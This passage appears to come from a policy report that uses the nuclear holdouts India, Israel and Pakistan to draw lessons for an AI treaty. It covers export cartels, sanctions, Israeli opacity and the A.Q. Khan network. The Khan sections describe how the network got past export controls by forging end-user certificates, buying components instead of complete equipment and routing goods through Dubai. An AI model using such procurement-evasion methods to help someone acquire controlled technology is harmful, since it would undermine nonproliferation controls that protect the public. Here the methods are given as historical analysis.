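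France was then outside the NPT itself, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group needed it. US officials expected Japan and West Germany to stay away if France did, and feared that French firms would undercut everyone else. French diplomats worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, so Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus. As a result, its first rules were weak. Canada wanted to sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. France refused, and the group left the requirement out. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and revived only after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's nuclear programme. By its own account, it adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992, eighteen years after India's test.

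The United States had moved sooner. A 1978 law required full-scope safeguards for US nuclear exports, and from 1980 the country stopped selling India nuclear fuel. This briefly left two American-built reactors at Tarapur without a supplier. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a 2012 report for the US Congress, describes how France supplied the fuel until it adopted the full-scope rule itself. China, not yet a member of the suppliers' group, then supplied it, followed by Russia from 2001 to 2004. The boycott still denied India most foreign reactors and technology for three decades, but it could not stop India from building its own. George Vest, a US official, had pointed out this limit when he assessed the group's first guidelines.

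An AI treaty could borrow this arrangement. The countries that make advanced chips and the machines used to make them could agree on export rules even if one of them stayed outside the treaty, as France stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a supplier with a veto can keep the rules weak, and the rules will affect a holdout less each year if it can make its own chips.

### The 1998 tests

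India tested five more devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May. The Indian government told parliament that NPT members had made matters worse by extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995, which in its view perpetuated the five powers' monopoly. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, made the case to American readers in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), asking why deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West.

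On 6 June 1998 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned both countries' tests in resolution 1172. It demanded that they not test again, called on them to stop developing weapons and producing material for them, and urged them to join the NPT "without delay and without conditions". It also declared that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. But it imposed no penalty and did not invoke Chapter VII. Neither country joined the treaty or stopped its programme, though neither has tested since.

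The United States and several other trading partners did impose penalties, but these began to weaken almost at once. In July 1998 Congress exempted financing for food exports, as much to help American farmers as South Asia. In October it let the president waive other sanctions for a year. President Clinton did so on 7 November, when the White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998) cited "positive steps" by both governments. Congress made the waiver authority permanent in 1999. On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush removed the remaining sanctions because he found that they no longer served US security interests, according to Rennack's *India and Pakistan* (2002). The main sanctions had lasted about six months at full strength and a little over three years in all. India's finance minister said afterwards that they "had no meaning"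 for the economy except for certain defence supplies, according to the Arms Control Association. He had reason to play down their effect, but the speed with which they were eased supports his claim.

### The deal of 2005–2008

On 18 July 2005, President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India. India promised to separate its civil and military facilities, put the civil ones under safeguards, continue its moratorium on testing and tighten its export controls. The plan required changes to American law and to the suppliers' rules, because both still treated India as a non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards.

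The two governments agreed on a separation plan in March 2006. Six of India's 22 power reactors, built or planned, were already under safeguards, and India would add eight more by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did India's fast breeder reactors, its enrichment plants, most of its plants for extracting plutonium, and the research reactors that had made plutonium for weapons. India shut down one of those research reactors, CIRUS, in 2010. Under the plan, India would decide for itself whether any future reactor was civil, and some of the reactors on the military side would keep supplying the public grid.

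In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act. It allowed the president to exempt a nuclear agreement with India from the full-scope requirement and from the penalties for its past tests, once India and other governments had met seven conditions. These included a credible separation plan, a safeguards agreement and a consensus decision by the suppliers. The exemption did not cover future tests, so another test would end American exports. The bilateral agreement of July 2007, however, did not mention testing, and it promised support for a fuel reserve. A spokesperson for India's governing party said the reserve would keep reactors running if other countries cut off supplies after a test, but American officials denied that the promise applied in that case.

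Indian politics then nearly ended the deal. Communist parties whose votes kept Singh in office objected that it aligned India too closely with Washington, and four left-wing parties withdrew their support in July 2008. Singh narrowly survived a confidence vote, and on 1 August the IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement. The agreement covers the facilities that India lists. Its preamble allows India to take "corrective measures", which India has never defined, if foreign fuel supplies stop. India also signed an Additional Protocol, but its version only requires India to report its nuclear exports and does not give inspectors the wider access that other countries accept.

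The suppliers' group met twice that summer. Some members wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested again, and a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology. The text the group adopted in September 2008 contained neither condition. It said that the exemption was "based on" India's commitments, including its voluntary moratorium on testing. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption void, but the group could stop supplies only by consensus, so any member could block the exemption's reversal, just as any member could have blocked its adoption. Congress approved the bilateral agreement within weeks, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate, and the agreement took effect on 6 December.

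### Bringing a holdout in, or paying it to stay out

The Bush administration defended the deal by arguing that thirty years of isolation had not disarmed India. India had a fairly good record of not passing nuclear technology to others, and could be more useful as an ally in non-proliferation efforts than as their target. Robert Joseph, the official in charge of arms control, predicted that the deal would strengthen the non-proliferation regime. Inspectors would gain access to eight more reactors, and India would follow the export rules of the suppliers' group without being a member. India also voted with the United States against Iran at the IAEA in 2005 and 2006, despite its friendly relations with Iran. An American ambassador had warned publicly that Congress would reject the deal if India did not.

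Critics replied that India had given up almost nothing. Robert Einhorn, a former US official, told Congress that several of India's pledges only reaffirmed existing positions, and the Indian embassy said much the same of all of them except the safeguards. India accepted no limit on producing material for bombs. Imported fuel for its civil reactors might even help the weapons programme by freeing India's own scarce uranium for military use. NPT members had agreed in 1995 and again in 2000 that countries outside the treaty should not get the same nuclear help as those inside. India now got that help and chose which of its facilities inspectors could visit, which only the five nuclear-weapon states had previously been allowed to do. *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr, 2011) listed the end of a universal export rule among the drawbacks and noted that Israel and Pakistan were interested in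 similar treatment. China meanwhile agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan.

Later events support what the critics said about the size of India's concessions more than what they said about the damage the exemption would do. No NPT member has left the treaty over it. SIPRI estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads at the start of 2008 and 190 in 2026, but Pakistan, which received no exemption, went from about 60 to 170 over the same years. This suggests that the deal, including the uranium it let India import, was not the main cause of the growth, although the comparison is imperfect because each country builds in response to the other. The harm to the treaty's bargain is harder to measure. Members may have refused later demands for stricter inspections partly because India had escaped them, but nobody can say how many would otherwise have agreed.

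The commercial results disappointed the Americans. France delivered 300 tonnes of uranium to India, and Kazakhstan and Russia also signed supply contracts. But in 2010 India's parliament made reactor suppliers, as well as operators, liable for accidents, and American firms hesitated to sell under that law. No American reactor ordered under the deal has produced electricity in India.

India also wanted to join the suppliers' group, where it could help make the rules it had promised to follow. The United States announced its support in November 2010, and members discussed it in 2011 and 2012 without deciding. In 2011 they also agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to NPT parties, which took back part of the 2008 exception. India formally applied in 2016, and Pakistan applied as well. China insisted that members first settle how to treat any country outside the NPT. India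 has since joined the three other main export-control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials, but it remains outside this one. If India joined before Pakistan, it could veto Pakistan's entry, because the group decides by consensus.

India's exception is an awkward precedent for an AI treaty because other holdouts could learn from it. India kept its weapons and, after 34 years, regained most of the trade it had lost. Members of an AI treaty who wanted to bring a holdout partly inside the rules could ask for more in exchange, such as a cap on the restricted activity itself. The United States said it still wanted India to stop producing bomb material but did not insist. Partial safeguards would also be less useful for AI. Inspecting eight reactors keeps their plutonium out of bombs even if other reactors go uninspected, but inspecting eight data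 centres does little good if a ninth can train a superintelligence.

### Four crises

The argument so far rests on the premise that the world could tolerate India's and Pakistan's nuclear arsenals. But the two countries have had at least four serious military crises in the 28 years since both tested nuclear weapons.

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. India drove them back in a war that killed many hundreds of soldiers, but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. Bruce Riedel, who advised President Clinton on the region, later wrote that US intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials denied it. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the two countries massed about a million soldiers along their border and kept them there for most of 2002. In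 May of that year, an attack on the families of Indian soldiers brought the two countries close to war again.

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Indian aircraft then bombed a site in Pakistan proper for the first time since 1971. The next day Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, whom it returned within three days. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, the two sides exchanged missiles, drones and air strikes for four days, including Indian strikes on bases with suspected nuclear missions.

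All four crises ended without nuclear use, and the governments deserve some credit for limiting their aims in each. Foreign governments, chiefly the United States, also pressed them to stop. But India's strikes have reached further each time it has used force. In March 2022, during peacetime, India also accidentally launched a cruise missile without a warhead into Pakistan. The same error during one of the crises might have looked like the start of an attack.

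### How bad a war could be

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. The researchers modeled the climate with different amounts of soot, then used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight to model four staple crops and ocean fisheries and work out how much food each country would have. They assumed international food trade would stop. The last column below gives the number of people who would have no food by the end of the second year if everyone else received just enough to survive.

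| Weapons used by India and Pakistan | Yield of each, kilotons | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths, millions | People without food, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 | 926 |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |

Newspapers usually repeat the figure of more than two billion deaths, which comes from the last two rows. India and Pakistan together have about 360 warheads, so they could not fight the largest of these wars today, and neither has claimed a test near 100 kilotons. The wars in the first two rows are closer to what they could fight now.

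The famine estimates depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay aloft. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out, with little effect on the climate. Researchers from the group that produced the famine estimates replied that the simulated city contained too little flammable material. Nobody can settle this by experiment. If the higher soot estimates are even roughly right, most of the deaths would occur in countries that had no part in the war, and many of the dead would be citizens of NPT members that had fully complied with the treaty. The danger from the nuclear holdouts would then be less local than their aims suggest.

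### Why survival is weak evidence

The 28 years without a nuclear war in South Asia are only weak evidence that the risk was small all along. If the chance of such a war is the same every year, the chance of getting through all 28 years is 97 per cent at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, 75 per cent at a risk of 1 per cent, and 57 per cent at a risk of 2 per cent. Peace is the more likely outcome in all three cases, so observing it does little to distinguish between them. Someone who thought in 1998 that the yearly risk was equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 per cent should still give the higher figure a 37 per cent chance. By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out only yearly risks above about 10 per cent.

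Counting crises instead of years gives an even looser limit. If each of the four crises had a one-in-five chance of going nuclear, there would still have been a 41 per cent chance that none did.

A peaceful record is compatible with an annual chance of war of either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, but the difference matters because the harm would be so large. For the smallest war in the famine estimates, a 1 per cent chance means an expected toll of about 2.6 million deaths a year from hunger alone. A 0.1 per cent chance means about 260,000.

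The behavior of India and Pakistan is better evidence than the number of years they have gone without a nuclear war. Their repeated restraint suggests that fear of retaliation does influence them. But that evidence would not carry over to a holdout that might lose control of an AI. The holdout's past safety would be weak evidence about what would happen when it trained a much more capable system. Also, if an uncontrolled superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone able to check the record would find it clean. This problem hardly affects the nuclear record, because billions of people would survive an India–Pakistan war and could count it as a failure.

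## Israel: an arsenal that was never acknowledged

India's 1974 test led other governments to organise a boycott. Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967 and has never faced a comparable penalty. Its government does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, and no US president has acknowledged them since 1969. Most of what the public knows about this arrangement comes from the historian Avner Cohen and from William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records.

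### The reactor at Dimona

Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion began the project in 1955, when he asked Shimon Peres, the director general of the defence ministry, to find out how Israel could build a nuclear industry capable of producing explosives. Peres looked for a foreign supplier because he thought Israel could not do everything itself, according to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015). Israel dropped its request to the United States, which insisted on strict safeguards for any reactor that could make plutonium in quantity. France instead agreed in October 1957 to supply a large plutonium-producing reactor, a year after the two countries had joined Britain in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal. Israel built the reactor near the desert town of Dimona. In 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water on a promise of peaceful use, much as the United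 States had supplied heavy water for India's CIRUS reactor.

A French company also supplied a six-floor underground plant at Dimona for separating plutonium from the spent fuel. Very few people in France or Israel knew about it.

American officials learned of the reactor only in the summer of 1960, at least two years after construction began. When the US ambassador flew near the site that September and asked what it was, an Israeli official told him it was a textile plant. By December US intelligence had concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the project. Ben-Gurion told parliament it was a research reactor for peaceful use. The Americans had missed earlier clues, including a 1959 memo about the Norwegian heavy water that never got past the middle ranks of the State Department. Cohen and Burr think that if Washington had found out a year or two sooner,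 it might have ended the project by pressing France and Norway to stop supplying it.

### What American inspectors saw

President Kennedy insisted on regular visits by US scientists, who went to Dimona eight or nine times between 1961 and 1969, depending on the count. The table compares some of their findings with what historians now know. It draws on *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) and *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021).

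| Visit | What the US team concluded | What Israel was doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Israel had concealed nothing | Building a complex designed for weapons from the start |
| January 1964 | The team had seen all significant facilities, and a bomb was two or three years from any decision to build one | Building the underground separation plant |
| January 1965 | No near-term possibility of a weapons programme | Finishing the plant, at about this time |
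| 1966 | A "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium | Starting to produce weapons-grade plutonium |
| April 1967 | No separation plant existed or was under construction | Assembling its first devices, about a month later |

The rules of the visits help explain these mistakes. Before the 1965 visit, the State Department asked for two full days at the site, access to operating records and the right to take independent measurements. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol refused, saying the Americans came as invited guests, not inspectors. The team got ten hours on a Saturday, and its hosts ended the tour before it had entered every building. It still reported that the visit gave it a satisfactory basis for judging the site.

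The Americans also assumed that Israel had not yet decided whether to build a separation plant, and that they would notice if it built one. A December 1960 US intelligence report had said that the project included such a plant, but later estimates left this out, and Cohen and Burr cannot explain why. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on a claim from sources in Tel Aviv that the plant was complete or nearly complete. Inspectors who visited the following month said there was no such plant. The visits gave Washington false confidence, which was arguably worse than having no information, because Israel had set the terms of inspection.

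### The understanding of 1969

Israel had promised since 1965 that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter jets, discussed the meaning of that word with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador. Rabin thought a country introduced nuclear weapons by testing or publicly acknowledging them, while Warnke thought having all the parts of one was enough. As Burr and Cohen (2014) recount, the two governments completed the sale, each keeping its own interpretation. On Rabin's reading, Israel could build as many bombs as it liked without breaking its promise, as long as it didn't test or publicly acknowledge them.

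Senior officials in the new Nixon administration agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop its weapons work, but disagreed about how hard to push. The State Department wanted to start with persuasion. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, favoured pressure and warned in July 1969 that without it the United States would be part of "a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in a draft memo that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon refused to use the Phantom jets as leverage. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), he had already ruled out pressing any country to sign the NPT in a directive that February.

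On 26 September Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone. Historians have found no record of the conversation in either country's national archives, and when an aide asked Kissinger for the minutes, he wrote that he had never seen them. Cohen and Burr therefore infer what was said from later events. In October Rabin assured the White House that Israel would not become a nuclear power. Kissinger told Nixon in November that this provided a "rationale for standing down". On 23 February 1970, ten days before the NPT took effect, Rabin told Kissinger that in light of the two leaders' conversation Israel had no intention of signing. The White House then ended the Dimona visits without telling the officials who arranged them, one of whom was still trying to schedule another visit in June.

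Cohen and Burr infer from these documents that Meir promised not to test the weapons, declare them or let them become visible, and that Nixon in return stopped pressing her. The evidence for Nixon's part is stronger than for Meir's. He had given up his best means of pressure before they met, so he might have stopped pressing her whatever she promised. But Rabin's message shows that the Israelis, at least, believed they had an understanding.

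Under the resulting policy, which Cohen calls opacity, Israel makes no declaration and acknowledges no test, and the United States does not press it to join the NPT. *Nuclear Legislation for Israel* (Cohen, 2009) adds that Israel acknowledges no facts about its nuclear status, activities or capabilities. Some analysts suspect that Israel tested a weapon in 1979, when a US satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the evidence about the flash as mixed.

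Opacity can survive the loss of secrecy. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, revealed the underground plant to the *Sunday Times*, and the former head of France's atomic energy commission confirmed that France had helped to build it. Neither Israel nor the United States changed its official position. This partial knowledge helped Israel, because a weapon deters only those who suspect it exists. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Cohen's later book on the subject, opacity gave Israel deterrence without the political harm of disclosure.

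### Why silence was cheaper

According to a White House memo from about the spring of 1969, quoted by Israel National News, every Arab state except Algeria and Saudi Arabia had signed the NPT. Their leaders could suspect an Israeli bomb and still keep to the treaty. If Israel had declared or tested one, they would have had to explain at home why they had renounced a weapon that their enemy openly possessed. Kissinger seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that the real American aim might be to keep Israel's arsenal from becoming "an established international fact". In 1975 the State Department would not tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, partly because officials feared the repercussions in the Middle East if their answer leaked.

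Silence about the arsenal also let Washington avoid publicly breaching its own policy. The United States was asking most of the world to give up nuclear weapons permanently and could hardly make an open exception for a friend. Kissinger pointed out that, with Rabin's assurance on file, the government could say Israel had promised to remain a non-nuclear state as the NPT defined one. India's public tests in 1998 ruled out such a claim, and the United States imposed penalties.

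It is uncertain how far opacity restrained Israel's neighbours. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 even though it had nuclear weapons. Iraq and Libya later ran secret nuclear weapons programmes, though both had motives besides Israel's arsenal and neither succeeded. Israel's silence may partly explain why no Arab state has built a bomb, but technical difficulty and outside interference, including Israeli air strikes on reactors, also contributed.

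The arrangement also left the United States with little to bargain over, because it could not publicly ask Israel to cap an arsenal whose existence neither government would confirm. IAEA inspectors have never monitored Dimona, whereas India's 2008 deal at least brought more of its reactors under safeguards.

### The price inside the treaty

The NPT's Arab members have been less willing to keep quiet. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. Egypt and other Arab states were reluctant to make it permanent while Israel stayed outside. To win them over, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the conference adopted it along with the indefinite extension. The extension needed no further step, but the zone still required the consent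 of Israel, which had never joined the treaty and has not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention either. The Arab states had thus given up their strongest leverage, the threat to let the treaty lapse, in return for a promised zone that the resolution's sponsors could not create on their own.

The later review conferences, which work by consensus, gave them a weaker one. In 2010 they secured an agreement that the UN Secretary-General and the three sponsors would convene a conference on the zone in 2012. The final document also called for Israel to join the NPT. President Obama responded by assuring Israel that the United States would never ask it to undermine its own security, and that September American diplomats defeated an Egyptian resolution at the IAEA against Israel's nuclear weapons, according to The Forward's *Should Israel Abandon Policy of Nuclear Ambiguity?*. The zone conference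 did not take place in 2012, and Egypt walked out of an NPT preparatory meeting the next year in protest. At the 2015 review conference, a draft text required the zone conference to be held by March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada objected, and the review ended without a final document.

The Arab states then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In a 2018 decision, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to convene the zone conference by 2019. Israel and the United States stayed away when it opened. The United Nations (2026) lists 22 members at the conference's sixth session, in November 2025, with China, France, Russia and Britain as observers. The United States was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states not listed. The conference can draft a treaty for the zone, but without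 Israel the treaty would leave out the only state in the region that has nuclear weapons.

The 2026 review conference also broke down over the Middle East, though the zone was not the main obstacle. The last draft would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. Members will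 not hold another review until 2031.

Of the three consecutive conference failures, only the one in 2015 resulted directly from the dispute over Israel's position outside the treaty. The 2022 conference failed because Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In 2026 Israel mattered mainly because it was a nuclear-armed non-member that had helped to bomb a member's inspected sites. The treaty remains in force, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed after the conference that its legal obligations still stand, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). No Arab state has left over Israel, but the dispute has made it much harder for members to agree on anything new.

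### Living with not knowing

A holdout's partners can tolerate it in silence only if they accept not knowing how large its programme is or what its government plans to do with the weapons. *Israel's NC3 Profile* (2019), a study of how Israel controls its nuclear forces, notes that Israel authorises no public information about its nuclear posture. When the White House ended the Dimona visits, it gave up even the poor information they had provided.

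The United States could accept this because it did not expect Israel to use the weapons against it, and because a few dozen warheads more or fewer would barely have changed its own security. Neither was true for Egypt, which may be why it has led the campaign for the zone. American acceptance also depends on good relations with Israel. In 2010 Morton Halperin, a former White House official who had worked on the issue in 1969, warned that accepting opacity could become harder if Israel seemed unwilling to help the peace process.

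Outsiders' ignorance of Israel's nuclear progress nearly had consequences in 1967. As war approached that spring, Israel planned to explode a nuclear device as a demonstration if the country's existence was in danger, and its engineers assembled two or three devices for it. US inspectors had left Dimona about a month earlier, certain that Israel had no means of separating plutonium. No outsider is known to have suspected the plan at the time, and it became public only in 2017.

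## Pakistan and the A.Q. Khan network

From the 1980s until 2003, Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory, sold nuclear technology abroad. His known customers, Iran, North Korea and Libya, all belonged to the NPT when they dealt with him. Pakistan's arsenal mainly threatens India, but Khan's sales helped treaty members cheat. A holdout that other governments tolerate can therefore still do damage far beyond its region.

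### What Khan took from the Netherlands

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, but a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium hexafluoride (UF6) gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands in cascades, where each stage passes richer gas to the next.

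Khan learned this technology at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the British, Dutch and German enrichment company Urenco. He was there from May 1972 to December 1975, according to Expatica. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that staff at Urenco's plant in Almelo caught him reading secret documents he had not been assigned to translate. They had him moved back to Amsterdam and Dutch intelligence opened an inquiry, but he left the country before it got far. But Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister at the time and later prime minister, says in Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* that the CIA preferred to let Khan go and follow him.

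Khan took lists of Urenco's subcontractors as well as designs. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, notes that the *Washington Post* had reported this by 1979. The lists showed Pakistan which firms could make each part. According to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch government report that ministers kept from parliament concluded that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including a newer design called the 4M. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was later overturned on a technicality.

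Pakistan needed centrifuges because American and French pressure had blocked its attempt to make plutonium. Khan's laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, began with the P-1, a centrifuge with aluminium rotors. By the mid-1980s Khan was working on the P-2. Its rotors are made of maraging steel, an unusually strong alloy, and it spins twice as fast as the P-1 and enriches uranium more than twice as efficiently.

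### Sanctions waived for a war

The Symington amendment of 1976 barred US aid to countries outside the NPT that began enriching uranium for weapons, and the Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979 after discovering the Kahuta plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to waive the amendment for five years, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

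American officials knew the programme was continuing. In July 1982 Reagan sent a former deputy director of the CIA, Vernon Walters, to tell Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistani activities, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Zia later accepted a 5 per cent limit on enrichment, enough for power reactors but far too low for bombs.

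In 1985 Congress added two conditions to American aid. The Pressler amendment allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The Solarz amendment required aid to end if a recipient tried to smuggle material for nuclear weapons out of the United States. The first serious test of the Solarz amendment came in July 1987, when American agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who had tried to buy maraging steel and beryllium and to bribe a customs official for an export licence.

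Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US arms control agency, wanted to cut off aid to Pakistan, but the State Department feared that this would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan. In August a senior US diplomat, Michael Armacost, told Zia that Kahuta had apparently enriched uranium above 90 per cent. Zia replied that Washington would have to accept his word. After a court convicted Pervez, Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment in January 1988 and then waived it, according to the Wilson Center (1988).

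On 5 October 1989, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush still certified under Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device (Bush, 1989). A year later he did not renew the certification, and aid stopped. His administration had requested $564 million in aid for 1991 (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Pakistan also did not receive 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered, including 17 for which it had already paid about $650 million (Congressional Record, 1995).

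The penalty came too late to prevent Pakistan from learning to make weapons, and it may have made exports more likely. Two American officials later said that Mirza Aslam Beg, Pakistan's army chief, had threatened to give nuclear technology to Iran if Washington cut off arms sales. Beg denies authorising any transfers. The loss of the F-16s also left Pakistan short of ways to deliver a nuclear weapon, which was one reason it turned to North Korea for missiles. An earlier cut-off might not have stopped the enrichment programme, just as the boycott of India did not stop India's, but it would have come before Khan had much to sell.

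### How the network worked

The fullest public account of Khan's exports is a 2007 dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. One chapter, reposted as *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009), says that work on the P-2 centrifuge left Khan with surplus P-1 machines and parts. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he also reportedly ordered twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence services missed this because they thought he was buying only for Pakistan. Within Pakistan, only the president could question his shipments, and the security staff at Khan's laboratory reported to Khan.

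Khan and his partners sold through the same brokers and front companies that had supplied Pakistan. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick 2007), a talk by the dossier's editor, describes their methods. Buyers paid up to 50 per cent above the market price and often sent several agents after the same item in case a government blocked one of them. When export controls covered complete equipment, they bought its components, and sometimes unfinished parts that the rules did not mention. Many of these goods were dual-use, meaning ordinary factories used them too, so a supplier might not know what they were for.

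Sellers often had to obtain an end-user certificate naming the person or company that would use the goods, and the network forged these certificates. In one case, members in South Africa took old order forms from an innocent local company and changed the items listed so that a German firm would send them flow meters and other special equipment. They then shipped the goods through Dubai to Pakistan's enrichment plants.

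Surplus stock was enough for Iran and North Korea, but Libya wanted 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. At about 100 parts each, the order came to roughly a million components. Buhary Syed Ali Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged for workshops in several countries to make them:

- In Malaysia, a subsidiary of the oil and gas company Scomi set up a factory with 40 staff and made 14 types of component under a $3.5 million contract. Investigators cleared Scomi's officials of knowing what the parts were for.
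- In South Africa, an engineering firm built the pipework that feeds gas into the cascades and removes it. It filled eleven shipping containers and was worth an estimated $33 million.
- In Turkey, two companies assembled motors and electrical converters from imported European parts.

Most of these goods went through Dubai to Libya. At least 30 companies and middlemen took part in the network's trade at some point, some without Khan's direction. This made the network hard to shut down, since arresting Khan would not necessarily stop his suppliers from dealing with each other.

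### What the customers received

The table combines the IISS figures with the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), its report on Libya's nuclear programme.

| Country | Technology received or offered | Known or reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1987–1990s | P-1 drawings and parts, components for 500 P-1 centrifuges, P-2 drawings | $3 million in 1987 and a first payment of $3 million in 1993–94; total unknown |
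| Iraq, 1990 | Offer of enrichment technology and a bomb design; no known delivery | $5 million in advance, plus 10 per cent of later purchases |
| North Korea, late 1990s | About 20 centrifuges, drawings, special oils, a flow meter and training | Unknown; possibly missiles |
| Libya, 1991–2003 | 20 assembled P-1s, parts for 200 more, two P-2s, many P-2 parts, about 2 tonnes of UF6 and a bomb design | At least $100 million |

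Surplus stock cannot fully explain why Khan began to sell. Libya told the IAEA that he had offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, before the surplus had built up and three years before his first known deal with Iran. Libya disclosed this only after members of the network had revealed that their contacts with the country began before 1995. It said it had declined the offer because it lacked the engineers. Libya reached an agreement with Khan by 1991, but UN sanctions disrupted deliveries, and much of the equipment stayed in Dubai.

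The bomb design reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002, inside a bag from an Islamabad dry cleaner. The design was for a Chinese weapon of the late 1960s that weighed 453 kilograms and had a yield of about ten kilotons. The documents were about 95 per cent complete but lacked some key drawings. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had tried to build the weapon. Iran received a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a step in making a bomb. It is not known whether Iran or North Korea also received a full design.

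Even with the drawings, a country could be years from enriching uranium. Libya never received the rotating parts for the P-2 centrifuge and enriched no uranium. Iran got its first drawings in 1987, but twenty years later only about 370 centrifuges were running at its pilot plant. Its engineers blamed the poor quality of Khan's used components, some of which broke during unpacking and assembly. Still, the designs let them skip years of research, and Albright and Hinderstein think Iran would probably not have mastered centrifuges without the network.

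North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor. But in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a new uranium enrichment plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. It is uncertain how much Khan contributed to that plant, but the two dozen working centrifuges and the drawings he supplied would have given North Korea's engineers a good start.

### The BBC China and Khan's confession

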